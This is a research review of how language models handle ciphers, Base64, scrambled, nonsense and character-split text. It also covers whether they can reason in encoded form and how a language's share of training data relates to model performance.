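| Method | Tokens compared with plain text | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | o4-mini |
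|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesar (shift of 3) | 2.48 times | 99% | 90% | 90% |
| Atbash (reversed alphabet) | 2.44 times | 90% | 17% | 88% |
| Morse code | 6.90 times | 95% | 86% | 88% |
| Bacon (five As and Bs per letter) | 7.93 times | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Rail fence (letters rearranged in a zigzag) | 2.28 times | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Vigenère (shift changes with a keyword) | 2.41 times | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Playfair (replaces pairs of letters) | 2.27 times | 0% | 0% | 0% |
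| AES (modern encryption) | 4.77 times | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| RSA (modern encryption) | 13.66 times | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Caesar and Atbash both replace each letter with one fixed partner and need almost the same number of tokens, but GPT-4o scored 90% on Caesar and 17% on Atbash. Without examples, it scored 66% and 12%. Morse code needs nearly three times as many tokens as Atbash, yet GPT-4o read it well. The token counts are approximate because they come from GPT-4's tokenizer, which none of the three models uses, but the contrast between Atbash and Morse code is too large for that to matter much.

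Token counts are an imperfect measure of how a tokenizer affects reading. Morse code takes many tokens, but its dots, dashes and spaces mark where each letter begins and ends. In a Bacon cipher, tokens can run across the boundaries between the five-character groups that stand for letters. That cipher is also rare on the web, as Maskey and colleagues note, so its near-zero scores could come from tokenization, rarity or both. The test also limited answers to 1,536 tokens, which left little room to decode a long Bacon text letter by letter. Any reader should score zero on AES with a random secret key.

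Maskey and colleagues go further than their results support when they conclude that models decrypt only methods that occur in pretraining data and can't generalize to arbitrary substitutions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o4-mini both decrypted Atbash almost as well as Caesar, and the study didn't measure how often each cipher appears in training data. Atbash is also an ancient cipher with plenty of web pages about it, so it doesn't test whether models can apply an unseen rule. GPT-4o's failure on Atbash does fit the frequency explanation, and o4-mini's success is further evidence that reasoning reduces the effect of frequency.

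Tokenization probably makes every letter-based cipher harder, and it may explain why models that can add numbers reliably have trouble shifting letters. It is a poor explanation for why GPT-4 could read shifts of 1 and 3 but not 2. (Its effect across languages, where researchers measure fertility, or tokens per word, is a separate matter.)

### Substitutions that a model has never seen

In the tests of shift ciphers, the prompt stated the key. A general substitution cipher with an unknown key is much harder to solve. A human solver counts the letters, guesses that the most frequent one stands for *e*, looks for short words such as "the", and revises guesses that produce impossible words. Each encoded letter must stand for the same letter throughout. *ALICE* (2025), which presents a neural network built for such puzzles, reports that general language models often break this rule and invent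 text that doesn't fit the cipher.

*Rashid* (2026) made the task even harder by hiding the language as well as the key. GPT-5.1 had to decipher texts and then translate them into English, and it failed. When the original was in Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French, the model consistently guessed English. A strong prior would produce this kind of mistake, since English is by far the most likely language for a puzzle like this on the web.

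As with Base64, models that can write and run code can decode a rare shift as easily as a common one. They can also attack harder ciphers. In *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), some models attacked FEAL-4, a 1980s cipher far more complex than any letter substitution. Claude models recalled the published attack, though Sonnet 5 did not use it. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 did not recall it, but they described the cipher to a constraint-solving program, which found the key.

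Frequency in training data doesn't show whether a model can learn a new substitution from the prompt alone. *ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tests this by replacing tokens instead of letters. In one version, a given token always has the same replacement, so "school" might always become "apple". The researchers call this a bijective cipher because each token has exactly one partner, so a reader could in principle reverse the substitution. In the control version, "school" becomes a different random token each time, and nobody could recover the original. Both versions replace the same tokens, so any clues in the untouched words are equally available. The difference in accuracy therefore measures what a model gains from consistent substitution.

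The researchers also swapped tokens only with others of similar frequency, so that a rare word wouldn't become a common one. Each prompt contained solved examples, chosen where possible to include the test question's tokens. The models had to judge, for instance, whether a scrambled product review was positive or negative.

| Task, with 20 examples | Model | Random replacement | Consistent replacement |
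|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | Llama 3.1 8B | 64.7% | 72.3% |
| Amazon reviews | Gemma 2 9B | 80.8% | 85.0% |
| Sentence completion (HellaSwag) | Qwen 2.5 7B | 52.8% | 62.3% |
| Sentence completion (HellaSwag) | Gemma 2 9B | 37.1% | 36.6% |
| Pronouns (WinoGrande) | Llama 3.1 8B | 53.7% | 55.5% |

Consistent replacement improved scores in most combinations of model and task, usually by a few percentage points. With 50 examples, Llama's gain on Amazon reviews rose to 10.1 points. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored higher on both versions, but the gap between the two versions was no wider.

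The gain shows that models use a regularity they can't have memorized, but they may not be deciphering the text. If "excellent" always becomes "Tuesday", a model can learn from the examples that reviews containing "Tuesday" are positive without connecting "Tuesday" to "excellent". To look for deciphering, Fang and colleagues examined which tokens Llama 3.1 8B favoured internally just before each replaced word. As consistent replacements accumulated, the model's later layers began to rank the replacement above the original, but they showed no such preference when replacements were random. This suggests that the model had learned where the new word belongs, although repetition could explain some of the effect, since a consistent replacement also appears many more times in the prompt.

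## Reading leetspeak, scrambled words and text split into single characters

Damaged text is easier to restore than enciphered text because much of the original survives. A shift cipher changes every letter, so the reader needs the key or a way to find it. A misspelled sentence has no key, but its intact parts and context often leave only one sensible reading. Here is "The nurse carried two heavy boxes to the kitchen" after five kinds of damage.

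| Damage | Result | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Leetspeak | Th3 nur53 c4rr13d tw0 h34vy b0x35 t0 th3 k1tch3n | 24 of 40 letters |
| Inner letters shuffled | The nrsue cierard two hvaey beoxs to the khicten | Every letter, with the first and last of each word in place |
| Nonsense content words | The blorn tasped two grell vonks to the drimmet | Grammar words, endings and word order |
| Noise after every character | T.h.e. .n.u.r.s.e. (and so on) | Every letter in order, with as much noise as text |
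| One token per character | T, h, e, space, n, u, r, s, e (and so on) | The whole text, without the tokenizer's usual grouping |

The five inner letters of "kitchen" have 120 possible orders, but only one produces a common English word. If the first and last letters can move too, there are 5,040 orders and two common words, "kitchen" and "thicken". The rest of the sentence rules out "thicken". In the cipher tests, GPT-4's tendency to produce likely text often made its answers wrong. With damaged text, the same tendency helps a lot in recovering the original words, although it can still replace a surprising word with an ordinary one.

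### Leetspeak and scrambled words

Leetspeak's substitutions are widely known but ambiguous. The digit 1 can stand for *i* or *l*, and digits can also be ordinary numbers. In "1 4m 14" ("I am 14"), the first two digits stand for letters and the last two give an age. The substitutions also change the tokens. A tokenizer with a single token for "kitchen" will probably split "k1tch3n" into several.

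Few researchers have tested models on leetspeak separately. In *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*, Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026) included it among 15 kinds of everyday changes to text, such as typos, slang and emoji. They found that Llama 3 models compressed to 4 bits per weight answered the altered trivia questions about as accurately as the uncompressed model. Their example of the mildest setting changes only one character in a question, so the test is weak evidence about text written entirely in leetspeak.

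Researchers have studied scrambled words for longer. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) scrambled sentences from news stories published between March and August 2023, which the models of the time were unlikely to have memorized. GPT-4 restored "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs ermtnoTuna" to "Jon Rahm won the 2023 Masters Tournament". Even when the researchers shuffled all the letters in every word, GPT-4 removed more than 95% of the edit distance between the scrambled and original sentences. In one set of results, GPT-3.5 removed 90% when the first and last letters of each word stayed in place, but only 73% when all the letters were shuffled.

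GPT-4 could also answer questions using scrambled text. Cao and colleagues tested it with clean evidence, scrambled evidence, and evidence replaced by random letters. Its accuracy was higher with clean evidence than with random letters, and fully scrambled evidence preserved 87.8% of that gain. On mathematical word problems with reasoning steps, scrambling the question lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 66.9% to 64.2% and GPT-3.5's from 52.8% to 29.9%.

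The researchers couldn't explain why GPT-4 was so much better, since OpenAI had published little about it. To test whether practice with misspelled text could be one cause, they trained the open model Llama 2 13B further on Wikipedia articles with scrambled words. It became better at unscrambling than Falcon 180B, a model about 14 times its size. Training on swaps of neighbouring letters, which resemble ordinary typos, also helped when the first letter of each word stayed in place. The web is full of typos, so exposure to them plausibly explains part of GPT-4's advantage, but larger models might also learn more from the same errors.

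### Nonsense words

A nonsense word preserves no letters of the original, so a reader has to infer its meaning from the sentence around it. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced most nouns, verbs and other content words with pronounceable nonsense but kept the word order, grammar words and endings such as "-ing". "He dragged a second chair" became "He dwushed a ghanc zawk". Given a paragraph of similar nonsense as context, a model translated this as "He dragged a spare chair".

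Longer passages show more clearly what models recover. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro translated part of a sports article on the day it appeared. The numbers were intact, and the model correctly inferred that "88 plonges for 884 spelchs" meant 88 receptions for 884 yards, a typical record for an American football player. But it named the wrong teams, and it turned "seven years of relative mediocrity" into "earlier seasons of steady growth" without the brackets it put around some of its other guesses.

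Researchers gave OpenAI's o3 a nonsense version of a post about whether Dutch breakfast bacon is safe to eat raw. o3 translated it as a post about the flavour enhancer MSG. When the researchers restored one word, "Netherlands", o3 wrote about Dutch smoked beef, and most of the rest of the story matched the original. The text contained no clue that the meat was pork. The model had recovered the situation (a shopper buys a food, tastes it and then reads the label) and filled in plausible details.

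A model may also recognize a passage that it saw in training. Gemini 3 Pro received a paragraph about American law with every content word replaced by "BLANK". It recovered the principle that federal law overrides state law and named Massachusetts, as the original did, although the blanks could not have revealed the state. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas note that the paragraph comes from a published paper and may have been in the training data. But the model wrote about cigarette packets where the original had hearing aids, which suggests that it wasn't simply reciting the paragraph.

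Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas present these as illustrations, with full results to follow. They also compared 150 original passages with their translations by converting each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. This measure is rough because a translation can score well for having the right topic even if it reverses an important claim.

Work on models' internal components partly explains how models can use the structure of a nonsense sentence. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) replaced every word in a set of test sentences with nonsense and found that the components that respond to grammatical structure depended only slightly on familiar words or meaning. A model can therefore identify "blorn" as the one who "tasped" the "vonks", but it can't work out from the structure alone that "blorn" means "nurse".

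### One token per character

Some people argue that language models cannot work below the level of tokens because they never receive the letters inside a token. Researchers can test this by bypassing the tokenizer's merges. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of "revolution" in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*. The word might normally be a single token, but if the vocabulary also contains "re", "v", "ol", "ution" and the single letters, it can reach the model as four tokens or as ten. The model will have had little or no training on these longer sequences.

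In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) gave models grade-school arithmetic problems in which every character was a separate token. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of weights.

| Model | Normal tokens | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.3% | 58.6% |
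| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.9% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.8% | 69.6% |

The largest Qwen model lost less than 3% of its correct answers, while the smallest lost 59%. The problems require a numerical answer, not a multiple-choice one, so guessing can't explain the high scores.

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test on 20 benchmarks. With one token per character, Qwen 2.5 7B kept 90.8% of its normal performance on average, Llama 3.1 8B kept 79.4% and OLMo 2 7B kept 62.0%. These averages overstate how well the weaker models did, because many of the benchmarks are multiple choice and guessing earns some points. For example, OLMo 2 fell from 77.0% to 32.4% on a set of hard science questions. That counts as keeping 42% of its performance, but guessing among four options would score about 25%.

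Steger and colleagues emphasize the losses from random splitting, which cut the accuracy of a Llama model with about one billion weights by 29.8% on puzzles about the letters in words. When they trained the model on randomly split text, its accuracy stayed almost constant however finely they split the test questions. The weakness therefore seems to come from too little training on split text, not from a fixed limit of the design. The loss also depends on the task. A Llama model with eight billion weights fell from 83.8% to 72.3% on the letter puzzles, but only from 81.4% to 80.2% on questions about everyday physical situations.

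Unusual splits can even improve performance. When Zheng and colleagues split words into separate letters, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at counting letters rose from 66.5% to 73.5%. This removed only about a fifth of the errors, so tokenization is not the only reason that models miscount letters. When the researchers grouped digits in threes from the right (1, 000, 000) rather than from the left, as the tokenizer does (100, 000, 0), the model's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

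These results refute the strong claim that models cannot work below the token level. They show that a model can assemble words from letters. Recovering the letters inside an ordinary token is a different skill, and GPT-4's near-perfect spelling of single-token words is evidence of it. The weaker claim that tokens make working with letters harder, especially for small models, remains plausible.

A model may reply poorly to split text even when it can read it. Zheng and colleagues also tested base models, which have had pretraining but no post-training. When a user who liked hosting guests asked for a recipe, one base model's answer began "I aam glade tio hear" and went on to mention guests at home, so it had evidently understood some of the request. The researchers suggest that split text looks misspelled to a model, and that a base model misspells its answer because it continues text in the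 same style. Training on instructions and replies largely removed the problem. In their experiments, the important part of this training was separating the user's message from the reply, which lets a model answer in normal spelling however the message is written.

*How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that randomly changing 5% of characters altered GPT-2's output more than replacing 5% of words did. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference from its normal output was 0.54 for characters and 0.21 for words. The comparison is uneven, because changing 5% of characters damages about 23% of five-letter words. GPT-2 is also a small base model from 2019, so it may have been copying the errors in its input.

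### Noise between the letters

Zhuo and colleagues made the arithmetic problems much harder by inserting random characters after every character, including spaces and punctuation. The insertions prevent the tokenizer from joining letters, and the model also has to ignore at least half of its input. The Qwen models below ran in thinking mode, reasoning at length before answering.

| Model | No noise | One per character | Two | Three |
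|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% | 80.0% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.4% | 79.8% | 52.2% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 95.6% | 57.5% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6% | 10.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Llama 3.1 70B scored 88.3% when each character was a separate token, so most of its collapse comes from the noise rather than the splitting. DeepSeek-Reasoner scored 70.6% with three noise characters, so Qwen3-30B's near-total failure does not reflect a limit of language models in general.

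Models often do better if they first write out a clean copy of the problem. When Zhuo and colleagues told Qwen3-30B to remove the meaningless characters from a problem before solving it, its accuracy with one noise character rose from 57.5% to 72.8%. With thinking mode off, the instruction raised accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0%, and a worked example used instead raised it to 78.8%. The example raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy from 10.0% to 50.8%. Both models could therefore restore more text than they did by default. With three noise characters, the instruction raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy only from 2.2% to 3.0%.

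Without thinking mode or special instructions, Qwen3-30B solved 93% of the problems that it had first copied correctly, 28% of those it had copied with errors, and 33% of those it hadn't copied at all. This comparison alone doesn't prove that copying helps, because problems that are easy to copy may also be easy to solve. The instruction is better evidence, since it changed the model's behaviour on the same set of problems. A correct copy probably helps because the model can then reason from ordinary words in ordinary tokens. In one of Cao and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 similarly unscrambled a mathematics question before working on it.

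### How models remove the noise

When models cleaned the text in their written reasoning, they wrote whole words, producing "the" as a single token rather than as t, h and e. They did so even when the worked example contained a clean copy split into single characters. Zhuo and colleagues had expected the models to follow a rule, as a person might, by copying one character, skipping the next and repeating. The researchers concluded that models probably recover the meaning first, as the text passes through their layers, and then write it out.

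The whole-word copies show that the models don't write out a letter-by-letter procedure, but are weaker evidence about what happens inside the models. Zheng and colleagues found that instruction-trained models write in normal tokens no matter how the input is split, so a model could pick out letters by position in its early layers and still write "the" as one token.

Other results are mixed on whether models use position to pick out the real characters. In one comparison, apparently with three noise characters after each real one, Qwen3-30B scored 67.1% when the noise was always the same character and 2.2% when it varied among 256 characters. Copying one character and then skipping a fixed number would work equally well on both. But regular spacing also helped. With thinking mode on, accuracy was 57.5% with exactly one noise character each time and 45.7% with a random number from zero to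 two. The average amount of noise was the same, so the model seems to use position to some extent.

Text length also affects accuracy. Adding a long, irrelevant background passage to the problem barely affected Qwen3-30B on clean text. With one noise character after each character and thinking mode off, the longest passage lowered its accuracy from 43.4% to 5.2%. Zhuo and colleagues argue that a model following a rule would stay accurate as the text grew. But a model that followed a rule with occasional errors would also do worse on longer text, as happens in Base64 decoding, although errors in irrelevant background should do little harm.

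The researchers also found that some attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens a model draws on, attended mostly to the real characters in Qwen3-14B. In Qwen3-30B, the internal states for clean and noisy versions of a problem had a similarity above 0.6 in most layers, where 1 means they point in the same direction. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how similar the states are for two unrelated problems. Chan and colleagues, who used a different measure of similarity, also point out that when damage changes how text splits into tokens, positions in the two versions no longer correspond. A comparison can then mix the effect of the new tokens with a real change in what the model represents.

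The attention patterns fit Zhuo and colleagues' hypothesis that models filter out noise internally, but they don't show that those heads do the filtering. Researchers could test this directly by switching the heads off and checking whether the model can no longer read noisy text but still solves clean problems.

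## Answering an encoded question and reasoning in the code

A model can answer an encoded question in three ways. It can write out the decoded question and then solve it in ordinary language. Similarly, models did better on noisy arithmetic problems after writing out a clean copy. It can also decode the question internally and write only the answer. Or it can reason in the code, writing its chain of thought in Base64 or a shifted alphabet. The same model may succeed with one method and fail with another, so its score on encoded questions depends heavily on which methods the prompt allows.

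Users can't always see how a model reached its answer. Many reasoning models write their chain of thought out of the user's view, so a model that shows only an answer may first have decoded the question at length in plain English.

### One sum by three routes

The problem "27+48=" is MjcrNDg9 in Base64, and its answer, 75, is NzU=. Solving it takes four steps: decoding Mjcr as "27+", decoding NDg9 as "48=", adding 7 and 8 to get 15, and adding 2, 4 and the carried 1 to get 7. Ways of answering differ in how many of these steps a model must finish before it writes the next token.

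| Route | Written before the answer | Work between written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding first | 27+48= 7+8=15 2+4+1=7 | One decoding or one sum |
| Answering directly | Nothing | Two decodings and two sums, all before the first digit |
| Reasoning in the code | Nys4PTE1IDIrNCsxPTcg | One sum and its encoding, plus rereading earlier steps in Base64 |

Decoding the question first is easiest because each result is already in the text when the model needs it. A model that answers directly has no such record, so it must work out the carry from the ones column before it can reliably write the 7 in 75.

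Reasoning in the code keeps the steps separate but adds work. The string in the table encodes "7+8=15 2+4+1=7 " in five groups of four characters, and the answer fills a sixth. The model must therefore encode six groups on top of the original four operations.

In principle, a model could learn to add directly in Base64 without decoding, but it would need separate patterns for each position a digit can take in a group of three bytes. The digit 7 is spread across the characters j and c in MjcrNDg9, but across N and z in NzU=, where it comes first in its group. The two numbers in a problem also line up with the groups in the same way only if the number of digits in each is one less than a multiple of three (two, five, eight and so on). A model that added directly in Base64 might well be more accurate at those lengths, while a model that decodes internally would be less likely to show that pattern.

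### Answering without written reasoning

Hagendorff (2025) uses the term "reasoning leaps" for reasoning that a model does internally between one token and the next, such as going straight from the end of a mathematical expression to its result. A model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps fit into one leap. Arithmetic in plain text gives an idea of how much current designs can do in one leap when they don't also have to decode the question.

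*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) used problems with one intermediate value, such as b = 2 + 3 and a = 1 + b. Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, wrote out both steps exactly right in 99.8% of problems. When it had to give only the final answer, it was right in 69% of 12,000 problems. The study found no signs that the model had worked out b before it began writing the steps, judged by a rule the researchers had fixed in advance. The model therefore seems to do the sum as it writes the steps. Without them, it has to form b internally or find a shortcut.

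Larger models can skip more intermediate steps but still make mistakes. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several other models to add two numbers of equal length and "write just the answer". They set 100 problems at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most of the models already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. The exception was a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code, though it sometimes failed to use the tool or miscopied the result.

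Two kinds of error made up 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In a misalignment, the model adds the numbers as if one were shifted a few places sideways. In a "close carry" error, it gets a borderline carry wrong. For example, the last column of 36 + 54 adds up to exactly 10, and a model that misses the carry starts its answer with 8 instead of 9. Models also wrongly carried a 1 when a column added up to exactly 9. One would expect close carry errors if a model writes from left to right and estimates whether the columns further right will produce a carry.

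Errors on close carries seem roughly independent, so the chance of a perfect answer shrinks with each close carry, as it does with each character of Base64. About a fifth of columns are close carries, so adding two 20-digit numbers involves about four and adding two 75-digit numbers about 15. If a model had a 5% chance of error on each (a figure chosen only for illustration), it would get 81% of the shorter sums right and 46% of the longer ones.

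Bie and colleagues don't say whether the models' hidden reasoning was switched off, so the models may have done unseen working before giving some of the answers. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. The results still matter for any test that uses encoded arithmetic, because a model that gets a Base64 sum wrong may have decoded it perfectly and then dropped a carry, as it might have done in plain text. A fair test would compare its answers with those it gives to the same sums in plain text, under the same limit on written working.

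### A question answered wholly in Base64

*My benchmark for large language models* (Carlini, 2024) contains nearly 100 tests taken from Carlini's own conversations with chatbots. In one of them, the model is given a question in Base64 and must answer entirely in Base64. Decoded, the question reads "What is one year after When president George washington born?" Washington was born in 1732, so the right reply is MTczMw==, which encodes 1733. The model has to decode the question, recall the date, add one and encode the result. It only has to give the answer, so the test measures direct answering and doesn't require the model to reason in Base64.

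The models of early 2024 failed at different points. Mistral Medium misread the question, in one case as a request for the number of letters in the English alphabet, and then explained itself in English. Google's Gemini Pro replied in Base64, but its replies decoded to phrases like "The Roman Museum". One reply ended with the last words of the question. Those words fell at a different position in Base64's three-byte groups and were therefore encoded as different characters, so the model can't simply have copied them from the encoded question. It had evidently read that part of the question but didn't answer the question.

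Another model came much closer. In five attempts, it wrote 1773 three times and 1733 twice, usually followed by stray characters. The Base64 forms of the two years, MTc3Mw== and MTczMw==, differ by one character, so the mistake could as easily be an encoding error as a wrong date. The scoring program only checked whether the decoded reply contained "1733", so it accepted "1733A". A right-or-wrong score doesn't show any of these details, so anyone who wanted to know which ability was missing would have to read the replies.

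### Translating a code and reasoning in it

The gap is larger in tests that require models to reason in the code. Nihal Jain reportedly found that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, decoded 94–100% of addition problems in Base64 but failed to solve them in Base64. In *All Code, No Thought*, Guo, Sleight and Roger (2026) tested models on 28 ciphers. The models translated enciphered text better than they reasoned in it, and they reasoned best in well-known ciphers such as rot-13.

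Length may explain part of this gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score for encoding random strings in *Base64Bench* implies that it wrote about 99.5% of Base64 characters correctly. At that rate, it would write the 24 characters needed for the working and answer to 27 + 48 without error 89% of the time. A worked solution of 750 ordinary characters takes 1,000 in Base64, and fewer than 1% of solutions that long would be flawless. Ordinary words are easier to encode than random strings, and one wrong letter rarely ruins an argument, but a wrong digit often does, and it carries the error into every later step.

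Copying errors can't be the whole explanation, because a model can make the same errors when translating a long passage. Something about writing new reasoning steps in the code must make it harder than converting existing text.

### Lack of practice

A model learns to convert Base64 from tutorials and software tests, which may contain very few worked solutions to problems. Ordinary prose, in which "7+8=" is followed by "15" many times, teaches it how an argument continues. To apply this in Base64, it has to connect the encoded start of a step to the plain text it knows, then encode the continuation.

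The better results in well-known ciphers support this explanation, as does Carlini's finding that models could write Base64 well but none of those he tested could even identify uuencoded text. Uuencoding is an older scheme that regroups bits in the same way as Base64 and differs mainly in which characters it uses. The two are about equally hard to carry out, but uuencoding has almost disappeared from use.

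Human languages show a milder form of the same gap. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), researchers gave models chains of thought in Swahili and Telugu to use in answering questions in other languages. Accuracy was usually higher when the researchers first translated the reasoning into English. The content was the same apart from any changes in translation, so the models made better use of reasoning in the language they had seen most. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of exposure to a language from that of token count, since Swahili and Telugu also tend to take more tokens per word than English.

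### Tokens that carry less meaning

In plain text, a tokenizer often keeps "15" or "therefore" as one token, so the model can later look it up in a single place. In Base64, the same content is usually spread over several tokens whose boundaries fall in the middle of the original letters and digits. A model that needs an earlier result must first reassemble it from those tokens.

Results from plain arithmetic suggest that token boundaries matter. GPT-5's tokenizer splits long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, leaving a shorter group at the end when the length isn't a multiple of three. Bie and colleagues found that GPT-5 added more accurately when there was no shorter group. When GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 misaligned two numbers, the most common shift was three digits, compared with one digit for the Gemini models, which appear to give each digit its own token.

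The same study gives a reason not to blame small tokens in general, because models with one token per digit made more misalignment errors overall. Other evidence also counts against this explanation. Large models can solve word problems given to them one character at a time, although they write their solutions in normal tokens. Text shifted by 13 places should break into fragments much as text shifted by 10 does, so token size can't easily explain why models reason better in rot-13 than in obscure ciphers. Extra tokens even have an advantage, because a model runs all its layers for each token and so does more computation for the same sentence.

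### Competition for the same computation

A model writing in Base64 has to use the same pass through its layers to work out both what comes next and how to encode it. If the two tasks draw on the same limited resource, a harder encoding leaves less of it for solving the problem.

*Testing for parallel reasoning in LLMs* offers some support. It gave GPT-3.5 either one or two independent problems, such as applying a function repeatedly, and required the model to solve them at a single token position. With two problems, the model managed about as many steps in total as with one, or fewer, so the tasks seemed to share the same capacity rather than run in parallel. GPT-3.5 is an old model, though, and two similar problems may interfere with each other more than a calculation and an encoding would.

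Work on models' internal states suggests that decoding, reasoning and encoding might take place in different layers. Ng (2026) describes an experiment by Evan Maunder, who gave a model the same sentence in English, Mandarin and Base64 and measured how similar its internal states were at each layer. According to Ng's summary of *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, the states became similar in the early layers, stayed nearly identical through the middle and separated again near the end, as the model settled on a form for its output. This would mean that the early layers decode the input, the middle layers can work on the problem and the last layers encode the answer.

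One sentence is very little evidence, and two unrelated sentences might also produce similar states in the middle layers. In a follow-up comparison of human languages, Ng found that by the tenth layer, sentences with the same meaning in different languages produced more similar states than sentences with different meanings in the same language. That comparison covered only two languages and two kinds of content, so it doesn't establish whether the same is true of Base64. Even if decoding and reasoning happen in separate layers, they would still compete to some extent, because each layer used for decoding or encoding leaves one fewer for a long chain of dependent steps.

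Of the three explanations, lack of practice has the best support, since it alone predicts that a model will do better on the more common of two equally complex codes. Lack of practice may lower accuracy partly because encoding and solving compete for computation. A model that has seen a cipher often can probably encode text with less computation, which leaves more for the problem. Researchers could test this by comparing encoded steps of equal length but different difficulty, such as copying a number and multiplying two numbers. If encoding takes computation away from solving, it should reduce accuracy more on the multiplication than on the copying.

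### Whether further training would close the gap

If lack of practice is the main problem, training should help, and examples are easy to make because a short program can turn any worked solution into Base64. Earlier results on split text are encouraging. A small model trained on randomly split words performed almost equally well however finely its questions were split.

Experiments with human languages are less encouraging. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025) found that even leading reasoning models of the time struggled to keep their chain of thought in a language that the user chose. Prompts that pushed them into that language worked better but made them considerably less accurate, especially on complex tasks. Further training on only 100 to 250 examples made the models much more likely to reason in the right language, but accuracy still fell markedly. Models see far more English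 than that during pretraining, so the study is weak evidence of what much longer training would do. The researchers suggest reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers.

Models can learn to reason in a medium that appears nowhere in their pretraining text. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes Coconut, a version of the small model GPT-2 altered by a team led by Shibo Hao. Coconut feeds its internal state back into itself instead of converting that state into words at each step. After training, it almost always did better than a GPT-2 trained to write out its reasoning, though both scored 98.8% on one logic test. But Coconut had an advantage over a model working in Base64, because it reasoned in its own internal state and had nothing to encode or decode.

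To reason well in Base64, a model would have to be trained until the conversion was nearly automatic, as it already seems to be for some models in rot-13. This seems achievable with enough examples, since Base64 is a single code with a fixed rule. Reasoning in Base64 would still be inefficient, because each step would take more characters, and probably many more tokens, than in English.

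## How the share of training data predicts performance in a language

A model learns a human language mostly from text that people have written in it, and most languages have little of that online. Developers can produce unlimited training text in Base64, but not in Yoruba, which tens of millions of people speak in Nigeria and Benin.

### Share, amount and number of speakers

A language's data share is the fraction of a model's pretraining text that is in that language. If a model is trained on 10 trillion tokens, a language with a 0.01% share still has one billion tokens. At two tokens per word, that is 500 million words, or 5,000 books of 100,000 words each, which is more than most people read in a lifetime.

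A larger share doesn't always mean more text. A language with 0.05% of a one-trillion-token corpus has five times the share of the language above but only half as many tokens. The number of speakers is a poor guide to both share and token count. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) uses MADLAD-400, a public collection of web text in more than 400 languages. The collection has 363 billion tokens of French and 7.9 billion of Hindi, although several times as many people speak Hindi as their first language.

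Developers can also raise a language's share by repeating its text. Longpre and colleagues trained some models on a trillion tokens, 5% of them English and 0.72% Swahili. That is 7.2 billion Swahili tokens, but MADLAD-400 has only 770 million distinct ones, so the models were trained on the same Swahili text about nine times. Because the mixture limits repetition, the shares of the rarest languages reflect how much text exists. Klingon, invented for *Star Trek*, has a larger share (0.0020%) than Wolof, the most widely spoken language of Senegal (0.0011%).

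### The correlation in MEGA

In *MEGA*, an early large comparison of language models across languages, Ahuja, Diddee and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models on 16 sets of questions covering 70 languages. They then looked for factors that could explain the differences between languages. OpenAI hadn't disclosed the mix of languages in the training data for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so the researchers used the disclosed mix for GPT-3 instead, which covered 119 languages and was about 93% English.

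Scores rose significantly with the amount of data on four tasks:

- **PAWS-X:** deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing
- **XNLI:** deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither
- **XCOPA:** choosing the more plausible cause or effect of an event
- **XQuAD:** finding the answer to a question in a passage

This correlation uses an estimate of GPT-3.5's training mix, and the real mix may have been different. It also can't show whether a language's share or its amount of data matters more. Within one corpus, share is the token count divided by a constant, so both correlate equally with performance.

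Ahuja and colleagues also found that scores fell as fertility (tokens per word) rose, and they warn that fertility is probably correlated with the amount of training data. They point out that fertility can't explain the gap between French and Japanese, which have similar fertility in OpenAI's tokenizers. GPT-3.5 scored 72.1% in French and 67% in Japanese on PAWS-X, and GPT-3's training data contained about 3.5 billion French tokens and 214 million Japanese ones. But French also shares an alphabet and thousands of words with English, and Japanese doesn't, so similarity to English could also explain the gap.

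Another of their experiments gives better evidence that the language itself was the obstacle. GPT-4 chose the right ending for short stories in Burmese 77.6% of the time, and its accuracy rose to 93.2% when the researchers first machine-translated the stories into English. The model could evidently do the task, and most of its errors in Burmese came from reading the language. For GPT-3.5 in Urdu, translation raised the XNLI score only from 49.1% to 54%, compared with 76.2% on the English originals. Translation errors probably explain some of the remaining gap.

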